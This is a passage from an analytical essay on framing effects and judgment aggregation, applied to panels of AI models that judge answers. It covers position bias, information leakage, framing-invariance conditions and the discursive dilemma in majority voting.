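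Bartels and the sampling theorists can agree about which considerations a person holds but differ over whether a mixed set of them amounts to an opinion on the question. If 90% of someone's considerations favour one side, it seems reasonable to say that the person has an opinion and that an occasional contrary answer just reflects what happened to come to mind. At 60%, this is much less clear. We might call the person mildly in favour, ambivalent or undecided, and nothing in the survey would show that one of these descriptions was right and the others wrong.

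### Several belief states in one person

*Fragmentation* offers another way to explain conflicting answers without denying that people have beliefs. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. He explained that they had belonged to separate fragments of his belief system, which guided his behaviour in different situations, and that he had never used all three at once. When he noticed the conflict, he corrected it.

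On this view, the question "what does this person believe?" may have no answer until a context is specified. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop this idea by asking what information a person can use for which task. Someone who can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" may still answer at once when asked whether "dreamt" is one. The person has the information in both cases but can use it only for the second task.

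A fragmentation theorist could say that the disease problem activates one set of a person's attitudes when the question mentions saving lives and another when it mentions deaths. Each set would be coherent. This claims more than that the person gives two answers. If we may posit a new fragment for every answer that does not fit, no pattern of behaviour could count against the person having beliefs, and the explanation would be empty.

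Lewis's example avoids this difficulty because each fragment explained many things. A belief about which way the street ran would have affected how he gave directions, which way he turned and where he expected to see the sun set. If a panel prefers X when X comes first and Y when Y comes first, we should ask whether each supposed fragment explains a comparable range of behaviour. If the panel also ranked X above Y on separate criteria, defended that ranking and used it in a further task, all while X came first, there would be some reason to say that a belief state was active in that context. If the order changed only the final vote, it would be simpler to call this a response to order.

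### Framing in human groups

A panel resembles a committee more than a single person, so it matters whether discussion or voting protects human groups from framing. *From individual preference construction to group decisions* (Milch, Weber and colleagues, 2009) describes two earlier experiments with different results. In 1986 Margaret Neale and colleagues found that groups showed a weaker framing effect than individuals. In 1993 Paul Paese and colleagues used a version of the disease problem and found that the effect depended on which frame the members had already considered alone. Groups given the same frame again showed a stronger effect, at least when the frame concerned gains, while groups given the opposite frame showed a weaker one.

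Milch and colleagues then tested 34 groups of three people who already knew one another from clubs or work. They chose between two research programmes to protect 600 students from a virus. When the question described how many students each programme would protect, 50% of individuals and 56% of groups chose the riskier programme. When it described how many would become infected, 80% of individuals and 82% of groups did. With so few groups, the difference between frames was not statistically significant for groups, but it was also not significantly smaller than the difference for individuals.

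Larger studies suggest that the effect in groups is real. *Web-conferencing as a viable method for group decision research* (Handgraaf, Milch and colleagues, 2012) adds 33 groups that met online and reports the predicted framing effects both online and in person. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on foreign-policy decisions, in which groups were about as susceptible as individuals to several biases, including a greater willingness to take risks when facing losses.

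Group discussion can even reverse a framing effect. Milch and colleagues also asked people to weigh a smaller prize today against a larger one in three months. Groups whose members first saw the question together were far more patient when asked to delay a prize than when asked to bring one forward. Individuals were slightly more patient when asked to bring one forward. The researchers note that the two versions were only nearly equivalent, so this is weaker evidence about framing than the virus problem.

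The 34 groups that worked on the virus problem wrote down reasons for their choices. Of the 22 that did not mention certainty, 20 chose the gamble, compared with only three of the 12 that did. The groups wrote their reasons after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice rather than reporting what led to it. But the pattern fits the idea that a group's decision depends on which considerations come up, much as Zaller and Feldman proposed for individuals.

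### The argument from parity

A defender of panels can now argue as follows:

1. People and human committees change their answers with framing.
2. We are right to credit them with judgments anyway.
3. Panels of models do not differ from them in any way that matters here.
4. So a panel's flips do not show that it has no judgment.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, but it is unclear what the second premise means. The students in the disease problem certainly have many judgments, such as that 600 is more than 200 and that deaths are bad. It is much less obvious that a student whose answer would reverse with the description has a judgment about which programme is better. Many people who learned of both answers would say that this student had not made up their mind. If they are right, parity supports the view that a panel that flips on X and Y has no judgment about them either.

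The argument works better against the strict form of the first premise in the argument from flips, on which a single change of answer rules out a judgment. A driver who knows that the speed limit is 50 may say the opposite when an official form asks about it with two negatives. We attribute the wrong answer to the form because everything else the driver says and does fits the belief that the limit is 50. So people can have a determinate judgment that one equivalent wording fails to bring out. A defender of panels may make the same allowance if there is similar evidence, independent of the misleading presentation, of what the panel thinks.

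Critics of parity reply that for people, such evidence is plentiful. We ascribe judgments to the driver against a background of steady behaviour, such as slowing down at the sign, warning a friend and resenting a fine. Davidson's argument depends on such a background. Even the disease problem does, since the researchers could not have posed it to students without stable beliefs about numbers, diseases and death.

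Panels do have some stable background. Judges reverse their verdicts less often when one answer is clearly better, and the safety judges that Weng and colleagues tested changed many more verdicts when the policy changed in substance than when only its wording did. The reply therefore shows only that a panel's steady behaviour consists mostly of more verdicts. An interpreter can check a driver's doubtful answer about the speed limit against independent evidence from the driver's conversation, actions and emotions, but usually has only the votes in doubt as evidence of the panel's view of X and Y.

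Unlike a panel that only votes, people can also notice that their judgments conflict and reconsider them. Tversky and Kahneman compare framing effects to the way mountain peaks seem to change in relative height as a traveller moves. The traveller concludes that some of the impressions must be wrong. Similarly, they say, people want their preferences not to depend on the frame, and usually reconsider when they discover that they do. For Bergamaschi Ganapini, this kind of reaction is what marks an attitude as a belief. The panel cannot react this way because it never receives its two verdicts together.

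This reply is weaker than it looks. Tversky and Kahneman assert that people reconsider, but they did not measure how often, and they add that people are often unsure how to resolve the conflict. They also say that people are normally unaware of other ways to frame a problem, so most human inconsistencies go unnoticed. If people still have beliefs in those cases, it must be because of what they would do if they noticed. We can likewise ask what a panel's members would do if they saw its conflicting verdicts. Some conflicts may not need correcting, if a frame carries information that makes a different answer reasonable.

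### One question or all of them

Much of the disagreement about framing comes from confusing the conclusion that a person has no determinate judgment on a particular question with the conclusion that the person has no determinate judgments at all. Framing effects support the first conclusion in some cases, but they give almost no support to the second, because the experiments that reveal them depend on many beliefs that stay the same when the framing changes.

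The best-known experiments also use closely matched options. The certain programme in the disease problem saves 200 people, and the gamble saves 200 on average. The paired bets in the casino had equal expected values too. When options are this close, a small effect of the description or the response format can decide the choice. If the certain programme had saved 590 people, few students would have preferred the gamble under either description. So the experiments show that people can lack a settled preference between closely matched options, but people may still have firm preferences between options that differ greatly in value.

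Students with no settled preference may be in different states of mind. One may judge the two programmes equally good. Another may feel strongly drawn to each and be unable to weigh saving some people for certain against the chance to save everyone. A third may never have considered the matter and be making up an answer. Only the first has a determinate view of how the programmes compare, yet all three could choose the certain programme under one description and the gamble under the other. To find out which state a student is in, a researcher would have to do more than ask which programme the student prefers, for instance by offering "equally good" as an answer or by asking for reasons.

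If a panel's answers reverse systematically with the framing, and no framing is better evidence than the others of what the panel thinks, the human cases do little to support the claim that it has a view on the question. They suggest that someone can have thousands of settled beliefs and still have none about which of two options is better.

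## Which changes of presentation should leave a judgment unchanged?

Framing invariance requires the same answer across equivalent presentations, so it requires nothing until someone specifies which presentations are equivalent. If no two different prompts are equivalent, a judge that always picks the first answer satisfies the condition, because it never gives two answers to the same prompt. If all prompts about X and Y are equivalent, a judge violates the condition by picking X when asked which is shorter and Y when asked which is more accurate.

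Tversky and Kahneman left this question to the decision maker, expecting that people who reflected on two descriptions would want to treat them alike. Later evidence is mixed. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch of people who had answered both versions of the disease problem and been swayed by the framing. In one experiment, 69% of them said afterwards that the versions should be treated the same, but in another only 47% did. In their own experiment, McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of participants, but only 15% changed a rating when they saw the descriptions side by side.

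Asking a panel's members whether two prompts are equivalent would settle even less, since their answers might also depend on how the question is worded. Someone has to use other grounds to decide whether the prompts are equivalent.

### Three kinds of equivalence

Two statements are *logically equivalent* if each entails the other. For example, a treatment has an 85% survival rate if and only if it has a 15% mortality rate.

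Two expressions have the *same reference* if they pick out the same thing. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, discusses the standard example of Hesperus, the bright body visible in the evening, and Phosphorus, the one visible in the morning. Both are Venus, but a person who doesn't know this can reasonably believe they are different. Similarly, "answer X" and "the answer that Claude wrote" may refer to the same text, but a judge learns who wrote it only from the second phrase.

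Two presentations carry the *same information* if a reader can draw the same relevant conclusions from both, including conclusions from the fact that someone chose that presentation. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin in front of a patient to decide whether to quote the survival rate or the mortality rate. The patient can't infer anything from which rate the doctor quotes, so the two descriptions carry the same information. If the doctor chooses freely, the descriptions may carry different information, even though they are still logically equivalent.

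### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that a framing effect can be called irrational only if both frames convey the same information. In their example, a listener can learn something from whether a speaker describes beef as "75% lean" or "25% fat". Speakers tend to mention whatever is more plentiful than they would expect, so "75% lean" suggests that most beef is fattier. Sher and McKenzie call this *information leakage*. The wording reveals the speaker's reference point, and a shopper who wants lean beef has reason to care about it.

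The argument needs only Bayes' theorem. Let $C$ be the fact that the beef is leaner than usual, and suppose it is true of half the beef on sale. Suppose also that sellers say "lean" about 90% of the leaner beef and 60% of the rest, and otherwise say "fat". Then

$$P(C \mid \text{“lean”}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.6, \qquad P(C \mid \text{“fat”}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.2$$

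A shopper who ignored the wording would be ignoring evidence. In general, if a speaker is more likely to use a frame when $C$ is true than when $C$ is false, hearing that frame makes $C$ more probable.

Logically equivalent statements support exactly the same inferences, but a listener also knows which one the speaker said and can draw inferences from that. Sher and McKenzie point out that an experimenter cannot implant a bare fact in someone's head. The same is true of an operator who writes a prompt.

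People pick up such signals. In one experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, each participant had a full cup of water and an empty one, and was asked to pour half the water into the empty one and then place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Those asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this explanation of the beef example with a rival one, that "lean" simply has more pleasant associations. An experiment on basketball suggests that inference alone can produce a framing effect. People valued a player who "made 40% of shots" more than one who "missed 60%", and those who read "made" also tended to guess lower scoring rates for typical players. The researchers then gave other people both figures along with one of those guesses, and the guesses alone reproduced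 the effect. In a second experiment, basketball experts, who presumably already knew how often typical players score, showed a much smaller effect for the player but the usual one for a medical treatment.

If people respond to a frame only because of the information it conveys, they should stop responding when it conveys none. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested this in six experiments with 1,211 people. The framing effect weakened consistently when the speaker and listener were in competition, but only occasionally when the speaker seemed less free to choose the frame. So people adjust to how far they can trust a frame, but they notice a rival's motives more readily than a speaker's lack of choice.

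Leakage also does not justify all framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established it for choices like the disease problem, where both options are framed in the same way and it is unclear why the frame should favour either. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* shows that missing information does not fully explain those choices either.

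### Frames that bring out different reasons

In 2022, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez made the bolder argument that a framing effect can be rational even when the person knows that both frames describe the same outcome. On his view, we always choose between outcomes as we see them in a certain way, and each way of seeing an outcome makes different reasons apparent.

One of Bermúdez's examples is Macbeth, who is deciding whether to kill King Duncan, his guest and kinsman. Macbeth would rather fulfill his duty to Duncan than murder the king. He would also rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution. Yet he knows that taking the throne means murdering the king, and that doing his duty means backing away. Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*. He thinks they can be a rational response to a complicated situation, provided the frames do not contradict each other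 or rest on false beliefs.

Several commentators were unconvinced by Bermúdez. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, say that he confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Macbeth likes the crown and dislikes the treachery, much as someone may like a flat's location and dislike its rent. Economists have always treated this as a trade-off. Weisel and Zultan do accept that framing can change how people perceive an aspect of an outcome.

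Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that Bermúdez's agents know the two descriptions refer to one outcome, which undermines restricting their preferences to the descriptions. Without that restriction, Macbeth prefers sparing Duncan to killing him and also prefers killing him to sparing him. His preferences are then cyclical in the ordinary sense, and whichever option he takes, he prefers another.

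Bermúdez answered that people cannot always combine such reasons into one overall preference, because a reason may seem less compelling once they step back from the frame that emphasized it. Dohrn objects that this may show that some reasons stop influencing us when we think neutrally, but not that preferences themselves depend on frames. He also asks why we should think Macbeth, who does kill Duncan, has a lasting preference for sparing him, when a wish to do so would explain his hesitation equally well.

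Even if Bermúdez is right, his argument does little to justify framing effects in most panels. His agents hold both frames in mind and know that they concern one outcome, while a panel member usually sees a single prompt. Swapping the order of two answers also doesn't draw attention to a new reason for preferring one of them. The argument might apply to a panel asked which answer a beginner would find more useful and then which an expert would respect more, but those are better described as two questions.

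A more modest defence starts from *incomplete preferences*. In *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022), Sher and McKenzie point out that invariance presupposes a complete ranking, in which any two options are either ranked or exactly equal. McKenzie and colleagues give an example that fits a panel well. Suppose a judge scores answers on accuracy and clarity, and gives accuracy a weight $w$ somewhere between two and three times that of clarity, with no exact figure. An answer with scores of 5 and 5 beats one with 4 and 6, because

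$$(5w + 5) - (4w + 6) = w - 1 > 0$$

The difference from an answer with scores of 4 and 7.5, however, is $w - 2.5$, which is positive for some permitted weights and negative for others, so the judge's standards do not rank the two answers. If the judge picks one answer under one frame and the other under another, neither choice is a mistake.

On this explanation the judge isn't irrational, but it also has no view about which answer is better, so the explanation can't help someone trying to show that the panel has such a view. Leakage doesn't have this problem, because a judge may have a definite view of the evidence each time and change it when the evidence changes.

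### Six changes a panel might meet

| Change | What it alters | Does a changed verdict count against a judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates listed in random order | Position only | Yes |
| Order taken from a search ranking | Position, and perhaps the evidence | Only if the ranking is too weak to justify the change |
| A synonym in the question | Wording | Yes, if the meaning is the same |
| A negated question | Wording, and what "yes" means | Yes, after translating the answers |
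| An added emotional tone or claim of authority | Often the evidence or the text being judged | Only if the addition is irrelevant to the question |
| A changed scoring criterion | The question | No |

If a coin toss decides which answer comes first, an answer's position is no evidence of its quality. So if swapping the answers reverses the panel's preference, and run-to-run noise doesn't explain the reversal, that counts against the panel having a judgment about that pair.

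Search engines try to put better results first, so the order of two results can be evidence of which is better. Suppose an engine ranks the better result first in 70% of pairs, using information that the texts themselves do not contain. From the texts alone, a judge thinks X has a 40% chance of being the better answer, which is odds of 2 to 3. Seeing X ranked first multiplies the odds by 7/3 and raises the chance to about 61%. Seeing Y ranked first multiplies them by 3/7 and lowers the chance to about 22%, so the judge should change its verdict when the order changes.

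A ranking that is right 70% of the time can justify a reversal only if the chance that X is better, judged from the texts alone, is between 30% and 70%. If that chance is 90%, seeing Y first should lower it only to 79%, so the judge should still choose X. The judge must also have some reason to think that the order came from a ranking. An operator who wants to test for position bias can state each answer's rank in the prompt and then vary only where the answer appears.

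**Synonyms.** Replacing "Which answer is better?" with "Which answer is superior?" should make no difference, but some apparent synonyms differ in meaning. McKenzie and colleagues mention a test by the linguist Bart Geurts in which two phrases that mean the same should be interchangeable inside a longer sentence without changing its meaning. The disease problem's two descriptions of the certain programme fail this test, since being glad that 200 people survive is not the same as being glad that 400 die. Human readers can also check a rewrite before the panel sees it, as Weng and colleagues' annotators did for safety policies. If the rewrite passes and the panel's answer still reverses, that is evidence against the panel having a judgment, though a single reversal on one odd wording is weak evidence.

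**Negation.** "Is X better than Y?" and "Is X no better than Y?" pose the same question, but "yes" to one means "no" to the other, so an operator has to reverse one answer before comparing them. "Is Y better than X?" is not the negation, since the two may be equally good, and a judge can consistently answer "no" to both. "Isn't X better than Y?" causes a different problem, because it suggests that the speaker expects a "yes". If the negation is strict and the wording carries no such hint, answering "yes" to both the question and its negation counts against the panel. Fukushima's groups did this when they endorsed some claims and their denials.

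**Tone and authority.** Whether a change in tone or authority should affect the verdict depends on what the panel is judging and where the change is made. If an operator rewrites a candidate answer in an angry tone, the panel is judging a different text. A changed verdict is then reasonable if the panel is asked which answer would better comfort a grieving customer, but not if it is asked which answer gives the right dose of a medicine, provided the rewrite leaves the dose equally clear. Anger in the operator's instructions is normally irrelevant to both questions.

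A note attributing a medical answer to a cardiologist is evidence about the answer's quality, especially when the judge cannot check the facts. The note has little bearing on which of two answers contains fewer words. An invented citation in an answer may mislead a judge that trusts it, while a judge that recognizes it as fake may mark the answer down, so either reaction can express a judgment. The reactions to tone and fake citations that Lukassen and colleagues measured in 2026 judges are therefore weaker evidence about whether those judges have judgments than an equal number of order flips would be.

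A panel can change its verdict without contradicting itself when the new wording changes the criterion. For example, "Which answer is more accurate?" and "Which answer is shorter?" can have different correct answers. *Framing* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2016) distinguishes redescribing a goal from revising it. "Prefer the answer with fewer factual errors" and "prefer the answer with more factual errors removed" may sound alike, but the second could favor an answer because it had more errors to begin with. Operators should test such pairs on examples where the two criteria might disagree. If the criterion has changed and the panel's verdicts never do, the panel may not be responding to the question.

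### If the panel knows that the order is random

An operator can add a sentence to the prompt saying that a coin toss decided the order of the answers. A judge that believes this can no longer justify changing its judgment with the order by treating position as a sign of quality, because the better answer was equally likely to come first or second. The judge could still doubt the sentence, but it would need a reason, such as a pattern across many items.

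Ghasemi and colleagues found that people often kept responding to a frame even when the speaker had little freedom to choose it, so the sentence may not remove the effect. A model might likewise have learned from texts in which the best item usually comes first, and still favor the first item in a prompt where that habit is useless. This would explain why its judgment flips, but the flip would still not be a response to the evidence about X and Y.

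Comparing a judge's flip rate with and without the sentence tests whether leakage explains the flips. If the judge flips often without it and seldom with it, that suggests the judge had been treating the order as evidence, though the sentence might also affect the judge in other ways. If the flip rate stays the same, leakage is a poor explanation. A defender could still say that the judge has no preference and uses position to break the tie, which is harmless when the judge must choose, but this defense again gives up the claim that the judge thinks one answer is better.

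### A usable condition

To apply framing invariance, an operator first needs to declare a set $E$ of presentations of a question $Q$. Three rules keep the set honest:

1. Every presentation poses $Q$, by the same criterion, and every possible reply translates into an answer to $Q$.
2. Given what the panel knows about how the operator chose the presentation, none of them offers a relevant reason for an answer that the others lack.
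3. The operator fixes the set before seeing the panel's verdicts, so that nobody can remove a presentation because it produced an awkward result.

For each presentation $f$ in $E$, let $\hat V(f)$ be the panel's most common verdict over repeated runs, translated into an answer to $Q$. The condition is then:

> A panel has a judgment on $Q$, relative to $E$, only if $\hat V(f)$ is the same answer $a$ for at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the presentations $f$ in $E$.

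The operator chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance, well below one half. Setting it to zero gives the strict version, in which one odd wording is enough to rule out a judgment.

The set should also include every combination of the changes. Suppose it contains ten wordings, each in both orders, for 20 presentations. A panel that always picks the first answer returns X in ten and Y in ten, and fails. A panel whose answer changes for only one wording, in both orders, gives the same answer in the other 18 presentations, and passes if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.1. But if the operator had tried ten wordings with X first and only one with Y first, the panel that always picks the first answer would have returned X in 10 of 11 presentations and also passed at that $\varepsilon$.

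For the panel at the start of the report, $E$ might contain just the two orders. If the operator chose between them at random and the panel had no reason to think otherwise, each answer wins in half of $E$, so the panel fails. If the panel instead had good reason to believe the order came from a reliable search ranking, the two prompts would break the second rule, and the change in its answer alone would not show that the panel lacked a judgment.

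## Can a panel's verdict depend on framing when every member is consistent?

The panel in the opening example flips because Model 2 flips. When a panel takes a majority vote on one question, an operator can fix this by replacing Model 2 with a steadier model. But operators often ask a panel several connected questions, such as whether an answer's calculation is correct, whether a correct calculation would make it the better answer, and whether it is the better answer. The panel's verdict on the last question can then depend on the presentation even if no member changes a vote.

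### How one judge can reach opposite conclusions

The explanation is easiest to see in a single person. Gold and List imagine someone who has to decide on a *target proposition*, such as "X is better than Y", and who first considers some *background propositions* that bear on it. The person's *initial disposition* on each proposition is the answer they would give if they considered it on its own. They consider the propositions one at a time, in an order that Gold and List call a *decision path*.

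Along the path, earlier acceptances override later dispositions. If $\Phi_{t-1}$ is the set of propositions the person has accepted so far and $\varphi_t$ is the next one, the new set is

$$\Phi_t=\begin{cases}\Phi_{t-1}\cup\{\varphi_t\} & \text{if } \Phi_{t-1} \text{ entails } \varphi_t\\ \Phi_{t-1}\cup\{\neg\varphi_t\} & \text{if } \Phi_{t-1} \text{ entails } \neg\varphi_t\\ \Phi_{t-1}\cup\{\varphi_t\} & \text{if neither, and the person is disposed to accept } \varphi_t\\ \Phi_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

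Gold and List apply this to the disease problem. A student may be disposed to accept that it is not worth risking saving nobody when a programme would save some people for certain. The student may also be disposed to accept that it is wrong to condemn some people to certain death when there is a chance that nobody will die. Given the facts of the case, the first principle supports the certain programme and the second supports the gamble. If the question mentions lives saved, the student may think of the first principle, draw the conclusion and stop there. If it mentions deaths, the student may think of the second principle first.

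These dispositions are *implicitly inconsistent* about which programme is better. A person's dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about a proposition if one consistent set of claims they are disposed to accept entails it, and another such set entails its negation. The conflict is easy to miss because the student need not be disposed to accept both a sentence and its denial. To find it, the student would have to work out what the principles imply together.

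The central theorem is that two paths can lead to opposite answers on a proposition if and only if the person's dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about it, meaning that one set of propositions they are disposed to accept entails it and another entails its negation. If there are two such sets, a person whose path starts with the first will accept all of it and then the proposition, while a person with the same dispositions who starts with the second will accept the negation. Conversely, everything a person accepts along a path either matches a disposition or follows from propositions that do, so if two paths end in opposite answers, the dispositions behind them must contain two sets that conflict.

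Implicit inconsistency is not enough to produce a framing effect. Gold and List add the empirical condition that the two presentations actually lead the person down the two paths. Their evidence includes a 1989 study that recorded what people looked at when they assessed gambles. People who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing the gambles than when choosing between them. Gold and List say more research is needed on when the condition holds.

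A model that judges answers could fit the same pattern. Suppose it is disposed to accept that X is more accurate, that Y is clearer, that the more accurate answer is better and that the clearer answer is better. A prompt that mentions accuracy first might lead it to choose X, and one that mentions clarity first might lead it to choose Y. Only an experiment could show whether the prompts have this effect on a particular model. But by the theorem, a judge whose dispositions are all consistent with one another would not flip in this way, so an operator can look for inconsistent dispositions.

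### Consistent judges, inconsistent majorities

This reassurance does not apply to panels. Suppose three judges consider whether X's calculation is correct ($p$), whether X is the better answer if its calculation is correct (if $p$ then $q$), and whether X is the better answer ($q$).

| | $p$ | If $p$ then $q$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
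| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. Judge 2 thinks the calculation is correct but that Y is still better, perhaps because it is clearer. Judge 3 has found a mistake in the calculation but thinks it would have been decisive if correct. Yet the majorities accept $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" while rejecting $q$, and these three judgments can't all be true.

Suppose the panel takes the questions in order, and earlier verdicts bind later ones. If it starts with $p$ and the conditional, it accepts both by two votes to one. These verdicts entail $q$, so the panel concludes that X is the better answer, despite a two-to-one vote against $q$. If it starts with $q$, it rejects $q$ and then accepts $p$. These verdicts entail that the conditional is false, so the panel rejects the conditional despite the majority for it. The panel's verdict on X therefore depends on the order of the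 questions, even though each judge gives the same answers in both cases.

This is the *discursive dilemma*. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces it to a puzzle about courts that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986, with earlier versions from 1952 and 1922. In a common version, a three-judge court must decide whether a defendant is liable, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. A majority finds that the contract was valid and a majority finds that the defendant broke it, but only one judge thinks both. The votes have the same pattern as those of Moen's tenure committee.

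List designed the model of decision paths for groups as well as individuals in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004). A group's initial disposition on a proposition can be its majority vote. The theorem above then applies to the group, but the group's dispositions can be implicitly inconsistent even when every member's dispositions are perfectly rational.

The order of votes can even produce a verdict that every member rejects. In an example from List (2002), the working paper that preceded the article, three members of a government consider whether to spend more on education, health and defence, and whether to raise taxes. They all agree that the budget allows two increases without a tax rise but not three. Each member supports a different pair of increases, and nobody wants higher taxes. If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out a tax rise,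 approves more money for education and health, and then has to refuse it for defence. If it votes on spending first, it approves all three increases by two votes to one and must then raise taxes.

Someone who controls the questions can exploit this. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2013) gives the example of a central bank's chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. The chair drops the question about prices and asks instead whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. The votes have the same pattern as those of the three judges above, so the board answers yes to both questions, which implies that prices will rise. Dietrich assumes throughout that members hold the same views whatever the agenda, so the reversal comes entirely from the choice of questions.

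How often this would happen depends on how the judges' views are distributed. If each of the three judges were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on $p$ and $q$, independently of the others, the majorities would conflict in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. Judges who tend to agree would conflict less often, and a unanimous panel never would. An operator does not need to estimate this rate, because they can check the votes for a conflict. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011), in *The Condorcet set*, show that the verdicts from majority voting in sequence depend on the order of the questions exactly when the majorities on the separate questions are inconsistent.

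### Can a better voting rule prevent it?

Replacing majority rule with another simple rule does not solve the problem. List proved that no rule can always settle every question and always be independent of the path if it applies the same test to the votes on each proposition, counts all members equally and accepts any combination of consistent and complete individual views. An operator who wants path-independence therefore has to give up one of the other conditions.

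Requiring a larger majority prevents outright reversals. It is enough for the panel to accept a proposition only when more than $(m-1)/m$ of its members do, where $m$ is the number of propositions on the agenda, counting each proposition and its negation as one. For nine judges and the three propositions above, this means at least seven votes. At most two judges then dissent from each accepted proposition, so at most six dissent from one or more, and at least three accept them all. Since those judges are consistent, so is the panel. However, the panel may leave some questions open, and which ones can still depend on the order.

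The problem also disappears if an operator can arrange the judges in a row, perhaps from lenient to strict, so that for every proposition those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. List shows that if the number of judges is odd, the majority's views are then the same as those of the judge in the middle. No such row exists for the three judges above, because each of them is alone on one of the questions and would have to stand at an end.

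Scores on a single scale automatically have this structure. Anyone who gives an answer at least 7 out of 10 also gives it at least 6, so majority votes on "at least 6", "at least 7" and so on never conflict, and together they yield the median score. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has three models grade each essay independently and takes the median of their overall scores. Such a panel avoids the discursive dilemma as long as it decides only the overall score.

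Other panels judge an answer item by item. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models vote on each assertion used to check an answer, and the majority decides whether the answer passes that assertion. In *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models on legal consultations, each judge's decisions on single items add up to a score, and the panel normally takes the median of the three scores. These methods can give different results. If each of three judges fails an answer on a different one of three assertions, the answer passes all three by majority vote and scores 100%. Each judge's own score would be 67%, so the median would also be 67%.

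The choice of rule affects real results too. *DLawBench* compared the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores. On two of its measures, more than half of the scores would have changed by more than 0.05 if the panel had used the mean instead of the median.

Clearer instructions sometimes help. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines rubrics that list criteria without explaining what to do when they conflict. A judge that picks a winner when they conflict has added an unstated premise, such as that accuracy matters more than brevity. In the example above, Judge 2 and Judge 3 disagree about such a premise, the conditional. If the rubric stipulated that a correct calculation makes X the better answer, Judge 2 would have to accept $q$, and the majorities would be consistent. But stipulating a rule does not always remove the problem, since the members of the court agree that liability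 requires both a valid contract and a breach and still face the dilemma.

### Wording and the choice of procedure

A panel that faces the dilemma can use either of two standard procedures. A *premise-based* procedure takes a majority vote on each criterion and derives the conclusion from the results, while a *conclusion-based* procedure takes a majority vote on the conclusion. A person has to choose between them, and *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009) found that wording can affect this choice.

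Bonnefon showed 260 people the judgments of seven experts about an employee. Four experts considered the employee competent and four considered the employee motivated, but only two thought both. Participants read an argument for each procedure and decided whether the employee was "competent and motivated". Later they saw the same pattern of votes with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" instead. The premise-based result was reached by 61% with the positive words and 45% with the negative ones. A second experiment asked 244 other people whether an employee was "competent or motivated", and 57% reached the conclusion-based result with the positive words, compared with 44% with the negative ones. In both experiments, people reached a procedure's result more often when it favoured the employee.

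These people answered two different questions, because an employee whom most experts call incompetent is in a different position from one whom most call competent, even if the table of votes looks the same. Everyone also saw the positive version first, so the order may have influenced the results, though Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

There can even be a good reason to change procedure, because the two make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose an answer should pass only if it meets two criteria, and each of three judges is right about each criterion 80% of the time, independently. The probability that the answer passes is then:

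| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets both criteria | 80% | 70% |
| The answer meets only one | 9% | 7% |

An operator should prefer the premise-based procedure if their main concern is rejecting good answers, and the other procedure if it is accepting bad ones. Bonnefon suggests that positive words make people worry about wrongly excluding someone, and negative words about wrongly including someone. But it is unclear whether participants chose a procedure with this in mind or reacted to the words automatically. A question's wording could also sway a panel's operator who picks the procedure after reading it. Operators can avoid this by choosing the procedure beforehand, based on which errors are worse.

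### From Bonn to Berlin

Even under a fixed procedure, the panel's verdict may depend on which propositions count as basic. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, illustrate this with the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. They imagine a committee of three that must decide whether the parliament should move and whether the government should. Each institution must end up in one of the two cities.

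| | Parliament moves | Government moves | Both in the same city | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Suppose the committee uses the premise-based procedure and treats the first two columns as the basic questions. Majorities want the parliament to move and the government to move, so both go to Berlin. But the committee could just as well ask whether the parliament should move and whether the two institutions should be in the same city. The answers to these questions also determine where each institution goes. Majorities answer yes to the first and no to the second, so only the parliament moves.

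Cariani and colleagues mention a third pair of questions that seems equally good, about whether the government moves and whether the institutions share a city. The majority again answers yes to the first and no to the second, so only the government moves. Each pair of questions produces a different member's view, although no member has changed their opinion.

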